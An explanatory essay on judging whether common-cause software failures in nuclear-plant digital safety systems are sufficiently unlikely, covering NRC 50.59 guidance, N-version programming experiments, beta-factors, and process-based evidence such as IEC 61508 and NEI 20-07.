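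In a third, more cautious example about the same sequencers, the engineers note that the plant's safety analysis report treats the sequencers as integral to the actuation system, so they must study what would happen if both failed. They find that some emergency equipment would not start, and the plant adds several manual switches. Operators would still see that the actuation system had called for the equipment, and would have enough time to start it by hand.

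The licensee found the failure unlikely enough to leave out of its answers to the 50.59 questions, but took the safer course of preparing for it anyway under a separate requirement. Today the licensee would have trouble relying on the first two examples, because the NRC did not direct its 2018 supplement at replacements of the actuation system.

### Could an independent reviewer verify the judgement?

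NEI and EPRI wanted licensees to answer the 50.59 questions in enough detail that "an independent third party can verify the judgements". They wrote that a bare yes or no provides no evidence of engineering judgement. The NRC repeated the third-party test in the supplement. It expects the file to discuss each factor's positive and negative aspects and how far the engineers relied on that factor. References should point to the relevant section or page.

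A reviewer with such a file for the sequencer could check that the NRC had reviewed the same version of the platform, that the licensee had completed the plant-specific actions, and that the test reports covered every requirement. These checks matter because a well-argued assessment can still cite a review of the wrong version. But she could not verify that the likelihood of failure was "much less" than that of a single failure, and could only decide whether she agreed with that judgement.

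The NRC also gives a weaker version of the test, in which a knowledgeable reviewer "could draw the same conclusion" from the file. When the evidence is borderline, a reviewer could reasonably draw either conclusion, so the file would pass whichever one the licensee had chosen. A stricter test would be to remove the conclusion from the file and ask several engineers to reach their own. If they disagreed, the written evidence would not be enough to settle the matter.

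A detailed justification can be much longer than the sequencer examples, which each fill less than a page. The NRC lists a 37-page worked example for the digital controls of a turbine-driven auxiliary feedwater pump among papers from a September 2014 meeting about the handbook. Length doesn't make an argument sound, but a reviewer can't check evidence that isn't in the document.

An outside check may also come late. NEI and EPRI note that licensees submit their 50.59 evaluations to the NRC at least every 24 months, so a relay may have been in service for more than a year before the NRC receives the evaluation. The rule does not require licensees to document a decision to screen out a change at the first stage.

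### How far can engineers trust their judgement of rare failures?

Reviewers may all agree and still be wrong. People get better at judging likelihoods when they find out how their earlier judgements turned out, and engineers who judge common-cause failures get far less of this feedback than weather forecasters do. A forecaster who gives a 30 per cent chance of rain knows by the next day whether it rained, and after a few hundred such forecasts can check whether it rained about 30 per cent of the time.

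Suppose an engineer believes that both timing relays will fail together on one demand in 100,000, but the true figure is one in 1,000. Technicians test the relays every month, which gives 360 demands over a 30-year career. If her estimate were right, the chance of never seeing both relays fail in a test would be 99.6 per cent. At the true rate, which is 100 times higher, the chance is still about 70 per cent, so her experience will probably give her no reason to doubt her estimate.

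Pooling the results would help, because if the engineer had misjudged 20 such pairs in the same way, she could expect about seven joint failures over those 30 years. A company, or better the whole industry, could record its "sufficiently low" findings and compare them with later failures to learn whether its engineers tended to be overconfident. This would still be slow, and the monthly tests might never create the conditions that trigger a fault.

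Engineers get quicker feedback on narrower questions. They can halt the processor and see whether the watchdog raises an alarm, or cut the power and see how the relay restarts. Their judgement is more trustworthy on such points than on the likelihood of a failure none of them has seen.

A structured argument helps because it shows which claims rest on tests, which on documents, and which only on an engineer's opinion. When the firmware changes again, the next engineer can find the claims that no longer hold. For example, a new version might keep the watchdog circuit but no longer be able to rely on the old version's service record.

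The 2017 draft included a useful step that the final table omits. After listing the evidence, engineers had to explain why it supported their claims and give arguments for and against. The NRC wanted to give readers a sense of how large the uncertainties were. For the sequencer, the arguments against would include the missing service record and the limited scope of the platform review. The final supplement still expects engineers to discuss the negative aspects of each factor, but a separate step would make them harder to overlook.

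A structured process cannot make up for evidence that nobody has collected or failure modes that nobody has thought of. If the engineers miss a failure in step 2, it will probably stay missing in the later steps. Reviewers who have the same training and work from the same file may well miss it too, so their agreement adds less assurance than the same number of independent reviews would.

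## Which design attributes make common-cause failure unlikely?

A rough formula sums up the path from a software fault to the loss of a safety function:

P(function lost) ≈ P(fault) × P(shared trigger, given the fault) × P(failure not contained)

Engineers can rarely measure these probabilities, but the formula helps sort the design attributes on the NRC's list. Simplicity and testability reduce the first probability. Segmented networks, and triggers that reach the copies at different times, reduce the second. Watchdogs, mechanical stops and backups reduce the third. Diversity, which means performing one function in two or more ways, makes the channels less likely to share a fault.

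The probabilities after the first are easy to overlook. In *Modeling of Digital I&C and Software Common Cause Failures*, Enzinna, Jockenhoevel-Barttfeld and colleagues distrust methods that attribute the whole failure probability to software defects and ignore what triggers them. They worked for AREVA, which sells a digital protection platform with many features for suppressing triggers, so they had an interest in making this argument. The argument is still fair, because a fault that nothing activates in service does no harm.

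### Fewer latent faults

The strongest evidence that a program has no faults is a test of everything it can do. Under the NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), reviewers can dismiss a common-cause failure on testing alone only if the tests cover every combination and sequence of inputs, every path through the logic and every change between operating modes. The applicant must also define the correct outputs beforehand, and the tested system must accurately represent the one the plant will install.

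Whether anyone can meet this standard depends on the number of cases. A device with three on/off inputs and no memory has only 2³ = 8 cases, because its output depends only on its present inputs. An analogue pressure signal converted to a 12-bit number has 4,096 possible values, and two such signals have about 16.8 million combinations. A test rig that runs 1,000 cases a second would finish these in under five hours. Three signals have about 69 billion combinations, which would take the same rig more than two years.

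If a device has memory, the order of its inputs matters. With three on/off inputs, there are 8ⁿ possible sequences of n steps. The rig could run every ten-step sequence in 12 days, but running every twenty-step sequence would take 36 million years. Testers can avoid running long sequences if they can set the device's internal state directly, because they then need to try each input only once in each state. A timing relay that counts tenths of a second from zero to ten seconds has 101 states, so with eight possible input combinations it has 808 cases.

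The freezing relay from the earlier example also keeps a 32-bit count of milliseconds, which has 4.3 billion possible values. If the count can affect the output, the 808 cases become about 3.5 trillion, and the rig would need 110 years to test them all. The week-long acceptance test covered only 14 per cent of the count's values and ended long before the overflow. The designer could have made the relay simpler by leaving out the continuous count and timing each start from zero, or more testable by letting engineers set the count just below its maximum and watch what happened.

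EPRI describes a simple circuit-breaker trip unit that reads one input, sets one output and runs a few diagnostic checks, always in the same order. It has no branches, interrupts or memory, and it does not keep the date or time. EPRI also recommends that designers of larger programmable equipment avoid date and time functions, since every copy would share any fault in them.

The NRC accepts that engineers can fully test only a few relatively simple digital designs. The relay is simple enough, but even testing all 808 cases would not reveal a wrong delay in its specification.

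### Fewer shared triggers

Two identical relays share every fault in their firmware, so designers can also try to stop a trigger from reaching both at once. Some triggers come from the computer's own workload. Enzinna and colleagues describe the "data storm", in which heavy network traffic overwhelms an operating system. A data storm would be especially harmful during an accident, which is also when many measurements change together.

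AREVA's TELEPERM XS platform repeats the same cycle and puts the same load on its network whatever is happening in the plant. Its designers also fix memory use in advance and do not let plant events interrupt the processor. An emergency therefore puts no more strain on the operating system than normal operation does. EPRI applies the same reasoning to a reactor trip system and judges that its operating system is very unlikely to fail in all channels during a plant disturbance. The application software, which carries out the plant-specific logic, still has to react to the disturbance. EPRI concludes that most of the remaining risk lies in mistakes in that software's specification.

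Segmentation divides a network so that a flood of messages in one part does not spread to the rest. Operating procedures can also keep channels from facing the same trigger at the same time. EPRI advises operators to send service requests only when absolutely necessary, and to one channel at a time so that a command that crashes one channel cannot crash them all.

Separating triggers in time helps only if someone notices the first failure soon enough. Operators notice immediately if a pump starts by mistake, but they may not discover a frozen relay until the next test.

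### Limiting the effects of a failure

A watchdog timer can put equipment into a safe state as well as raise an alarm. The NRC's 2024 guidance gives the example of one that does this without depending on the system's software. Such a timer may address some common-cause failures without any diversity.

The designer needs to know which state is safe. For a reactor trip system this is usually clear, because the safe action is to shut the reactor down. It is less clear for the pump relays, because a watchdog that started the pump immediately might overload a diesel generator that was still gaining speed. It would be better for the watchdog to start a separate analogue timer, or at least to raise an alarm.

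The NRC also lets engineers take credit for features outside the digital device, such as mechanical stops on valves and speed limiters on pumps. For example, a stop that prevents a feedwater valve from opening more than 80 per cent limits how much water a wrong command can send to the steam generator, whether the command comes from ordinary code or a neural network. The stop does not make the valve's controller more reliable, and it does not help if the controller wrongly closes the valve.

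A backup can handle more kinds of failure than a stop or a watchdog. But it has to work when the main system fails, so engineers need to know how often two different systems fail on the same demand.

### Why independently written programs fail together

In N-version programming, separate teams write programs from the same specification, and the system votes on their outputs. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), the idea dates from 1978 and later interested mainly people working on safety-critical systems, partly because N versions cost about N times as much as one. Language models have now made programs much cheaper to write, and people have started experimenting with many versions again.

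Developers use different teams in the hope that the teams will make different mistakes, so that their programs fail independently. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) shows why teams that work independently may still produce programs that fail together.

They treat each version as a random draw from all the programs that teams might write for the specification. Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly drawn version fails on input x, which measures how hard the input is to get right. When demands arrive at random, a single version fails with probability E[θ], the average of θ(x) over all demands.

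For any particular x, the two draws are independent, so both versions fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all demands gives

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The second step follows from the definition of variance. The first term, (E[θ])², is the probability of joint failure if the versions fail independently. The variance cannot be negative, and it is zero only if all demands are equally hard. In this model, whenever some demands are harder than others, two versions fail together more often than they would if they failed independently.

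Suppose that 1 per cent of demands are hard, with θ = 0.1, and that no version fails on the rest. Each version fails on 0.01 × 0.1 of demands, or one in 1,000. Both fail on 0.01 × 0.1², or one in 10,000, which is a hundred times the rate if they failed independently. If one version fails, the demand must be hard, so the other has a one in ten chance of failing too. These are the same figures as for the two relays with a beta-factor of one in ten, although here the teams share only the specification and the difficulty of the problem.

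Adding a third version reduces joint failures by a factor of ten, to one demand in 100,000, whereas independence would reduce them by a factor of a thousand. A system that takes a majority vote fails when at least two versions fail, which happens on about 2.8 demands in 10,000. That is less than four times better than a single version.

The formula gives an average over all possible pairs of programs, but a plant has only one pair, which may have no failures in common or may fail on exactly the same demands. The formula also applies to versions written by a language model. If the same model wrote them all, they may be more likely to fail on the same inputs.

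### Forcing the versions to differ

Eckhardt and Lee draw both versions from the same population of programs. In 1989, Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller considered what happens if the teams have to use different methods, such as different algorithms. Each method then has its own difficulty function, and the formula becomes

P(both fail) = E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. If method A has trouble with 1 per cent of demands and method B with a different 1 per cent, the two versions never fail together, which is better than independence. If half of the hard demands are the same for both methods and θ is again 0.1, both versions fail on one demand in 20,000, which is half the rate for two versions developed by the same method but 50 times the rate that independence predicts.

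Forced diversity can also make common failures more likely if the second method is poor. Suppose the same 1 per cent of demands are hard for both methods, but versions built by method B fail on half of them. One version of each kind will fail together on five demands in 10,000, five times as often as two versions built by method A. Designers therefore need a second method that is about as good as the first and whose versions tend to fail on different demands.

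NRC reviewers concentrate on the connections between the versions. In its 2024 guidance, the NRC expects each diverse portion of a system to be able to perform the safety function by itself. The portions must not share power supplies, memory or communications whose failure could defeat the function, or engineering and maintenance tools whose failure could affect them all. These rules remove known causes of joint failure, but following them does not show which demands each method is more likely to fail on. The NRC also notes that nobody has benchmarked the diversity-scoring method in one of its own research reports, so applicants should not rely on the score alone.

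The industry thinks regulators have relied too much on diversity. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Guidance for Addressing Common Cause Failure in High Safety-Significant Safety-Related Digital I&C* (2023), a draft for its members, warns that diverse systems address some sources of common-cause failure but not others, while adding complexity and cost. In a separate guideline, EPRI argues that some design and development attributes may protect better. Utilities would save money if regulators agreed, but the added complexity is also a safety problem, because either of two diverse channels can start equipment by mistake and technicians have to maintain two designs.

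### The Knight and Leveson experiment

John Knight and Nancy Leveson published the best-known test of the independence assumption in 1986. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification. The program used simulated radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. After each version had passed an acceptance test, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a reference program.

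The individual versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average version failed on about seven inputs in 10,000. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 of the million inputs, and as many as eight failed at once. If the versions had failed independently at their observed rates, such joint failures would have occurred on only about 126 inputs. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99 per cent confidence level. They limit this conclusion to "the particular problem that was programmed for this experiment", in a passage quoted on Ganssle's embedded-systems blog.

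By their counts, diversity clearly helped, but much less than a designer who assumed independence would have expected. Averaged over all 351 possible pairs, two versions failed together on about 13 inputs in a million. That is about 26 times the rate for two independent versions of average reliability, but about one-fiftieth of the failure rate of a single version. Majority voting among three versions would have reduced failures by a factor of about 19.

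*Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) then examined the faults themselves. Several of the student programmers had compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but not at the limited precision the program had to use. A programmer can make this mistake in any language, and Brilliant and her colleagues doubted that small changes in how the students worked, such as using different programming languages, would have prevented many of the joint failures.

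Algirdas Avižienis, a pioneer of N-version programming, and his colleagues argued that the experiment's development process had been too loose, and that stricter rules and more testing would have removed many of the shared faults. Others could object that students working on a small problem are a poor model of industrial teams. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, complained that some proponents had made inaccurate statements about their work. Their experiment was designed to test the statistical independence of failures, which is only one aspect of N-version programming.

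The experiment shows that independent teams do not guarantee independent failures, and Eckhardt and Lee's model gives a reason to expect the same problem elsewhere. The experiment cannot give a general figure for how often diverse programs fail together, and the critics may well be right that a stricter process would have led to fewer than 1,255 joint failures. However, better checking might even raise the proportion of failures that versions share, if it removes individual slips and leaves the mistakes that everyone finds hard to avoid.

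Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that when engineers need extreme reliability, neither testing nor subjective argument can justify assuming that programs fail independently. Suppose a designer multiplies two failure probabilities and concludes that a pair of programs fails on one demand in a billion. Checking this would take billions of test demands. Anyone who could run that many could measure the pair's reliability directly and would not need the assumption.

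### The beta-factor in plant risk models

Analysts who build a plant's risk model need a figure for joint failures even if the evidence is poor. They commonly use the beta-factor, β, which was one in ten for the two timing relays. They can estimate β for pumps and valves from maintenance records. If a shared cause produced 10 of 200 recorded pump failures and also disabled the redundant pump each time, β is 0.05.

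Software has few such records, so analysts choose a value. EPRI gives several examples:

| Arrangement | β | EPRI's main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Controllers from two makers perform one function from one specification | 1 | The most likely fault is a mistake in the specification |
| One make of controller trips the reactor on low pressure in one system and starts feedwater on low water level in another | 0.1 | The two measurements are not closely related in a small loss-of-coolant accident |
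| One make of controller sequences relays in one system and adjusts a valve in another | 0.01 | The functions and measurements are very different |
| Several identical, very simple trip units | 0 | The design is simple and the service record is long |

In the first example, buying from two makers gains nothing, so EPRI's designer uses the same make in both channels. The student experiment seems to favor using different versions, since pairs of them had an average β of about 0.02, but it measured only programming errors. Its reference program followed the same specification as the students' versions, so the experiment could not detect a mistake in the specification. EPRI thinks most of the remaining errors in well-made nuclear equipment are in the specification. If EPRI is right, a plant gains more by measuring a different quantity than by hiring a second programming team.

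The zero in the last row is harder to defend as a beta-factor. If identical trip units contained a software fault, a demand that activated it in one would probably activate it in the others, so β for software failures would be close to 1. EPRI's argument for zero is that such failures are too rare to matter. That may be true, but it concerns the probability of a fault or trigger, and analysts who use it to lower β may count the same evidence twice.

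Enzinna and colleagues assume complete dependence between redundant channels that run the same software. For functions that are similar but not identical, they recommend a β between 0.1 and 0.001, depending on how similar the inputs and algorithms are. They acknowledge that analysts must rely on expert judgement because hard data are difficult to obtain. This range spans a factor of 100, so the choice of β can matter more than any other figure in the calculation.

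Failure records can also mislead. In *Lessons Learned in PRA Modeling of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems*, Rolland and Schneider (2022) describe a risk model of a digital load sequencer and report that it was hard to tell hardware failures from software failures in the records. If a technician replaces a circuit board and restarts the system, the restart may have fixed the problem, but the record will show a failed board.

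Rolland and Schneider treated software failure as one event that disables the whole sequencer. They based the probability of this event on the sequencer's safety integrity level, a grade for how rigorously developers designed a system. Under this deliberately pessimistic assumption, software contributed significantly to the sequencer's share of the plant's risk.

At the same conference, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) reported almost the opposite in *Common Cause Failure Evaluation of High Safety-significant Safety-related Digital Instrumentation and Control*. They studied a digital system that starts emergency equipment, using a modified beta-factor method that separates the different things components have in common. In their model, shared software failures had little effect because the system was highly redundant and its digital components were very reliable.

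Both results may be reasonable because the systems differ, but neither team had observed enough joint software failures to check its inputs. When data are scarce, Bao and colleagues estimate software reliability by tracing failures back to human errors in development, though they say this gives only a rough estimate. A risk model can show how much a given β would matter to the plant, but its result is not evidence that β is small, because the model takes β as an input.

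### Pairing a complex channel with one that may be perfect

Bev Littlewood and John Rushby (2012) found a way to combine two channels without estimating how often they fail on the same demands. Channel A is complex and fails on a random demand with probability p. Channel B is so simple that it may be perfect, which means that it will never fail on any demand, however long it operates. Let q be the probability that B is not perfect. Then

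P(both fail) ≤ p × q

The argument has three steps:

1. Both channels can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect.
2. Whether B is perfect was settled when engineers built it, and does not depend on which demand arrives. If p and q are known, the probability that A fails and B is imperfect is therefore p × q.
3. At worst, an imperfect B fails on every demand that defeats A. The probability that both fail is then exactly p × q, and otherwise it is lower.

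If A fails on one demand in 1,000 and B has a one in 100 chance of being imperfect, both fail on at most one demand in 100,000. Hard demands do not invalidate this multiplication, as they would for two ordinary versions, because the third step already assumes the worst case for them.

Nobody knows p and q exactly, and the same mistake could make both high. Littlewood and Rushby allow for this with a probability C that a shared misunderstanding makes both channels fail on every demand. The limit becomes C + (1 − C) × p × q. If C is one in 10,000, the limit in the example rises from one in 100,000 to about 11 in 100,000. Nearly all of the remaining risk then comes from the shared misunderstanding, so having a separate team specify channel B would reduce the risk more than making either channel more reliable.

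The value of q is still a judgement, but engineers can support it with stronger evidence than they usually have for β. They can test every case for a device that has 808 cases, or prove mathematically that a short program meets its specification. They can't get similar evidence from diversity between two complex programs, because neither program is likely to be free of faults.

The arrangement suits only functions that a simple device can perform. For example, a neural network might adjust a feedwater valve while a separate trip closes the valve whenever the water level passes a fixed limit. This is the basic idea of runtime assurance. The trip would need its own level sensor, because a false reading from a shared sensor could cause both channels to respond wrongly.

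## Does a good development process make failure unlikely?

Engineers can completely test a device with 808 cases, but most programs are far too large for that. For those programs, a "sufficiently low" finding relies on evidence about how the developers worked, as it did for the emergency load sequencer. The reasoning is that careful work leaves fewer faults in a program, so it fails less often. This is plausible, but it shows only that failure is less likely than it would have been after careless work. The definition requires failure to be much less likely than the failures in the plant's safety analysis.

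### What counts as process evidence

*Developing a Bayesian Belief Network Model*, a 2018 NRC study, condenses the standards for nuclear safety software into 125 attributes of good work. These attributes cover five phases: requirements, design, implementation, testing and installation.

A good development process includes tracing each requirement through to the code and tests. For example, a plant may need its new timing relays to keep counting through a brief dip in supply voltage. Engineers link this need to a line in the software specification, then to the design, the code and a test, and check the links in both directions. This shows them whether any requirement is unmet and whether any code does something nobody asked for. But if nobody thought of the voltage dip, these checks won't catch the omission, because there is no requirement to trace.

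A separate team verifies each phase's work. This team should be technically, financially and managerially independent of the developers, so that a project manager with a deadline cannot overrule it. Configuration control gives each version a unique identifier and ensures that the verifiers hear about every change. Without this control, a plant could test one version of the relay's firmware and install another. When the maker did not work to nuclear standards, the buyer has to gather comparable evidence afterwards through commercial-grade dedication. For a learned controller, the records would also have to cover the training data.

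Development records are better evidence that people did the work than that they did it well. One study used defect reports from two projects, a control system for an American test reactor and the prototype of a Korean reactor protection system. The American reports listed nine defects and the Korean ones 33, although the programs were of similar size. The difference could mean that the Korean program was worse or that its verifiers looked harder.

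In its 1997 review of digital systems in nuclear plants, a committee of the US National Research Council found that software quality assurance typically checked whether developers had followed a process, rather than the quality of what they produced. Assessors cannot measure correctness directly, so they assume it is related to things they can measure. The committee wanted them to test that assumption against past projects.

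### Does careful work leave fewer faults?

Some industry figures suggest that a good development process leaves far fewer faults. The NRC study quotes 2008 estimates by the software consultant Capers Jones. The estimates use function points, which measure a program's size by what it does rather than by its lines of code. The last column below follows from the other two.

| Way of working | Defects introduced per function point | Removed before delivery | Defects left per function point |
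|---|---|---|---|
| Top rating for process maturity, plus Six Sigma quality methods | 4.8 | 98% | 0.10 |
| Second-highest maturity rating | 6.0 | 93% | 0.42 |
| "Spiral" development, in repeated cycles | 6.5 | 85% | 0.98 |

In these figures, the best process leaves a tenth as many defects as the worst. Most of the gain comes from finding mistakes, because the best developers make about three-quarters as many mistakes as the worst. But the researchers who used the figures did not know how many projects they came from, and companies with top ratings may also hire better programmers or choose easier work. Even at the best rate, a program of 50 function points, which the researchers took as typical for a digital protection system, would go into service with about five defects.

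Aviation provides a more direct comparison. DO-178B was for many years the main standard for airborne software. It sets 66 objectives for level A, which covers software whose failure could be catastrophic, and 65 for level B, the next level down. Level A also requires more thorough testing and more independent checks. After the developers of software for the C-130J transport aircraft had met the standard, analysts working for the British Ministry of Defence examined the code using static analysis, which looks for errors without running the code. Andy German reported in 2003 that they found safety-critical errors and no discernible difference between level A and level B code.

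The two levels of rigour have so much in common that a small difference would be easy to miss, and the analysts had no carelessly written code for comparison. The C-130J findings are therefore poor evidence against good process in general, but they are better evidence against assuming that one more level of rigour removes most of the remaining faults.

The National Research Council returned to the question in a 2007 report on dependable software of all kinds. Its committee considered a rigorous process necessary but not sufficient. It wanted developers to state which properties a program must have and give direct evidence that the finished program has them. A good process would help keep that evidence intact, for example by tying each test result to the version tested.

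### Do fewer faults mean fewer failures?

If a program has n faults, and fault i causes failures at a rate λᵢ, then as long as failures are rare the program fails at a rate of roughly

λ ≈ λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ

The number of faults in a program is a good guide to how often it will fail only if the faults cause failures at similar rates. Edward Adams of IBM showed in 1984 that these rates differ widely. He studied problems that customers had reported in IBM software products and estimated how often each fault would cause trouble on one machine. About a third of the faults would each cause trouble only about once in 5,000 years of running, while about 2 per cent would each do so at least once every five years.

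In a program with 100 such faults, the two most troublesome together cause at least 0.4 failures a year, while the 33 rarest together cause fewer than 0.007. Removing all 33 would cut the number of faults by a third but hardly change the failure rate. The NRC study cites an experiment with radar-tracking software in which the failure rates of individual faults also differed by orders of magnitude.

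This can favour a well-tested program, because testers and early users first find the faults that cause the most failures. The remaining faults may be numerous and still cause very few failures. However, Adams's rates describe ordinary use. In a standby pump, a fault that appears only during a voltage dip might cause no failure in decades of routine tests, yet commonly appear during a real loss of power, when the voltage dips and the pump is needed.

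Records of reported faults have a similar weakness. Shape of Code's *Call graph neighbourhood and fault prediction* (2026) points out that fault reports come from users, and that researchers can seldom find out how many users a program has or what they do with it. A short list of known faults may mean only that few people have used the program.

### Integrity levels and target failure rates

The international standard IEC 61508, which many industries use for electronic safety systems, seems to link the development process directly to a failure rate. It defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). A level 1 function that operates only on demand must fail on fewer than one demand in ten. The limit is ten times lower at each higher level, reaching one in 10,000 at level 4.

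For random hardware failures, engineers calculate whether the equipment meets the limit. For software, the standard gives tables of techniques, which it recommends more strongly at higher levels. For instance, it recommends mathematical specification methods at level 3 and highly recommends them at level 4. The experts who wrote the tables relied on their judgement of good practice, not on failure data, and nobody has shown that adding the level 4 techniques makes a level 3 program fail a tenth as often.

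For software and other design matters, the standard uses the term "systematic capability", meaning a degree of confidence, on a scale from 1 to 4, that the design is good enough for a given level. This is a weaker claim than a failure rate, but the levels' failure rates are easy to apply to software anyway. *Assessment of Technical Feasibility of Risk-Informed Approaches and Gaps* (Azarm and Khericha, 2020), a report to the NRC, found that civil aviation, the chemical industry and the railways rely on integrity levels, and that analysts put reliability data for certified equipment directly into their risk models. It also found little or no data on common-cause failures. An analyst who enters the level 3 limit as a program's failure rate is therefore treating a target as a measurement.

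The best evidence that certified products reach their targets is EPRI's review of software platforms built to systematic capability 3, cited in NEI's draft *Guidance for Addressing Software Common Cause Failure* (NEI 20-07, 2021). EPRI found no evidence of a software common-cause failure in more than 1.6 billion hours of combined operation, and NEI calls the results "conclusive".

The platforms have a strong record, but it is weaker evidence for the standard because NEI describes no comparison group of uncertified platforms. Years of use and correction in the field might explain the record instead. NEI also extends the conclusion to application software, the logic written for a particular plant. Each such program is new, so the platforms' record does not apply to it.

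### When the change is itself a fix

Licensees often change software to remove a known fault, but the fix can itself be wrong. In 2011, Zuoning Yin and colleagues studied bug fixes in Linux, FreeBSD, OpenSolaris and a commercial operating system. Of the sampled fixes for bugs found after release, between 14.8 and 24.4 per cent were incorrect and affected users. Of the fixes for concurrency bugs, which depend on the timing of tasks that run at the same time, 39 per cent were incorrect. Developers who had never worked on the files involved made more than a quarter of the incorrect fixes.

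The figure for safety software is probably lower, because nuclear developers check small changes more thoroughly than most operating-system developers do, and a relay is much simpler than Linux. But it is unlikely to be negligible. The NRC study cites industry figures from Jones in which bad fixes account for 10 per cent of all software defects.

Whether a fix is worth making depends on the fault it removes. Suppose a known fault stops both relays on one demand in 100,000. The maker offers new firmware that removes it but has a 5 per cent chance of containing a new fault that stops both relays on one demand in 1,000. Installing the firmware would raise the chance of failure on a demand from one in 100,000 to five in 100,000. Adams similarly concluded that once an IBM program had run for some hundreds of months, most customers would do better to fix faults that had troubled them than to install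 every fix in advance.

Process evidence for a change has to cover the change itself, because the developer's overall record shows little about whether the person who made the fix understood that part of the program, or whether the testers repeated the tests that the fix could have affected.

### NEI's design objectives

In NEI 20-07, NEI tried to tie process evidence more closely to common-cause failure. The document is meant for major safety systems, where licensees normally need the NRC's approval. It starts from a few "first principles". One is that software quality depends on complete and correct requirements. Another is that a fault causes a common-cause failure only if it meets the same trigger in several channels at once. NEI breaks these principles down into "safe design objectives", drawn mainly from IEC 61508. The licensee then writes an assurance case, a structured argument that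 links evidence for each objective to the claim that the software is acceptable. If the case succeeds, analysts need not assume that this software will fail in all channels, but they must still look for other shared weaknesses, such as data links.

An earlier draft, NEI's *Guidance for Addressing Software Common Cause Failure* (2020), argues that if the likelihood that developers introduce a defect is sufficiently low, the likelihood of a common-cause failure is "also sufficiently low".

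A low chance of faults would make failure unlikely, because software cannot fail from a fault it does not contain. If the chance that the software contained any fault were one in 10,000, its chance of failing on a demand could be no higher. But meeting a list of objectives cannot show that the chance of a fault is anywhere near that small. NEI's 2021 draft concedes that no method can guarantee completely correct requirements, design or code.

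NEI has a better argument in its principles about triggers. If a system in service meets only conditions that it has already met in testing and operation, and engineers have corrected every defect those conditions revealed, any remaining faults will stay dormant. This argument addresses failures directly instead of counting faults. But "conditions" has to include the program's internal state, since the relay that froze after 49.7 days received ordinary inputs on the day it failed.

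### Britain's second line of evidence

British nuclear regulators ask for two kinds of evidence about computer-based safety systems, one of which is "production excellence". The licensee must show good design practice, quality management and a test programme that checks every function. This resembles the American factor of process quality. If the assessment finds gaps, the licensee must compensate with further work aimed at them.

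The licensee must also provide "independent confidence-building measures". People independent of the supplier examine the finished software and assess the test programme. They may use static analysis, compare the compiled program with its source code, or run statistical tests that imitate real demands. Independent analysts used mathematical tools to check the code of the computerised protection system at Sizewell B, which began operating in 1995.

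The second requirement is valuable because it doesn't rely on a good process producing good software. Static analysis looks for faults directly, and it found some in the C-130J software after the developers had met their standard. Statistical tests estimate how often the program fails, however many faults it has. But analysts who work from the supplier's specification will carry over its mistakes. They also need access to the code, which the maker of a commercial relay may refuse to give.

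### From expert ratings to a failure probability

The most explicit attempt to put a number on process evidence is a Bayesian belief network, a diagram of causes and effects in which tables of probabilities describe the links. Littlewood, Strigini and colleagues (1998) built an early one for nuclear software and had to devise ways of getting these probabilities from experts. The tables grow quickly as influences are added, and with five influences that can each be high, medium or low, an expert has to consider 243 combinations.

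The NRC study built a larger network, which works as follows:

1. An expert rates each attribute of the process. "Medium" means that the developers carried out all the required activities satisfactorily, and "high" means that they did more.
2. The network infers the quality of development and of verification in each phase.
3. Development quality determines how many defects enter the program per function point, and verification quality determines the chance of finding each one. Defects that nobody finds pass to the next phase.
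4. The number left at the end is multiplied by the average probability that a single defect causes a failure on demand.

For a program of 50 function points with medium quality throughout, the average results are about 144 defects introduced and five left.

No process rating can provide the figure needed for the last step, so the researchers took it from service records, which covered several thousand demands on digital protection systems without a failure. They left out the one software failure they knew of, in a load sequencer, because nobody had counted the demands on such sequencers. Their statistical model gave an average failure probability of 5.5 in 10,000 demands. They divided this by five, the number of defects in the typical program, and got about one in 10,000 per defect.

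They then applied the network to the American control system and the Korean prototype:

| | American control system | Korean prototype |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of defects left | 6.0 | 9.9 |
| Average probability of failure on demand | 6.0 in 10,000 | 9.5 in 10,000 |
| Median probability | 9 in a million | 19 in a million |
| 95th percentile | 14 in 10,000 | 24 in 10,000 |

The averages are at least 50 times the medians, so the network's estimates are very uncertain. The averages are also close to the 5.5 in 10,000 from the service records. The Korean prototype's average differs from that figure by less than a factor of two, even though the expert rated all 11 verification attributes in its test phase as low. Operating experience therefore determines the estimate's general size, and the process ratings only adjust it.

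Uncertainty about the program's size had a larger effect. The researchers had to estimate the Korean program's function points from its lines of code, and their estimates ranged from 42 to 120. Over that range, the average number of remaining defects rose from 7 to 30.

In the network, raising the quality of verification during installation from medium to high removed 65 per cent of the remaining defects, but raising the quality of requirements work made almost no difference. This is hard to believe, since NEI and EPRI trace most problems with digital systems to the specification. The network produces this result because it gives later phases a good chance of catching any defect from earlier ones, even a wrong delay in the specification.

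Seven experts on nuclear software supplied the network's numbers, but only two completed the whole questionnaire. Five of their estimates for the number of requirements defects per function point, at medium quality, were 0.012, 0.1, 0.7, 1.0 and 4.0. The highest is more than 300 times the lowest. Three experts put the chance that high-quality verification would catch defects left over from an earlier phase between 0.75 and 0.85, while two put it at 0.3 and 0.12. Two experts thought that installation neither added nor removed faults, although that phase had the largest effect on the result. Leaving out the two most unusual opinions on defect density reduced the estimated number of defects introduced during installation by 59 per cent.

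The researchers had little access to development records and meant the study as a test of the method. They say it would be inappropriate to base regulatory decisions on the results. Later work has tried to reduce the guesswork. *A novel approach for software reliability analysis* (2021) traces software failures to human errors during development and compares a system's development quality with that of similar existing systems. Its results for a digital reactor trip system agreed with values in the literature, but this supports the method only to the extent that those values are accurate, and too few software failures have been observed in protection systems to check them closely.

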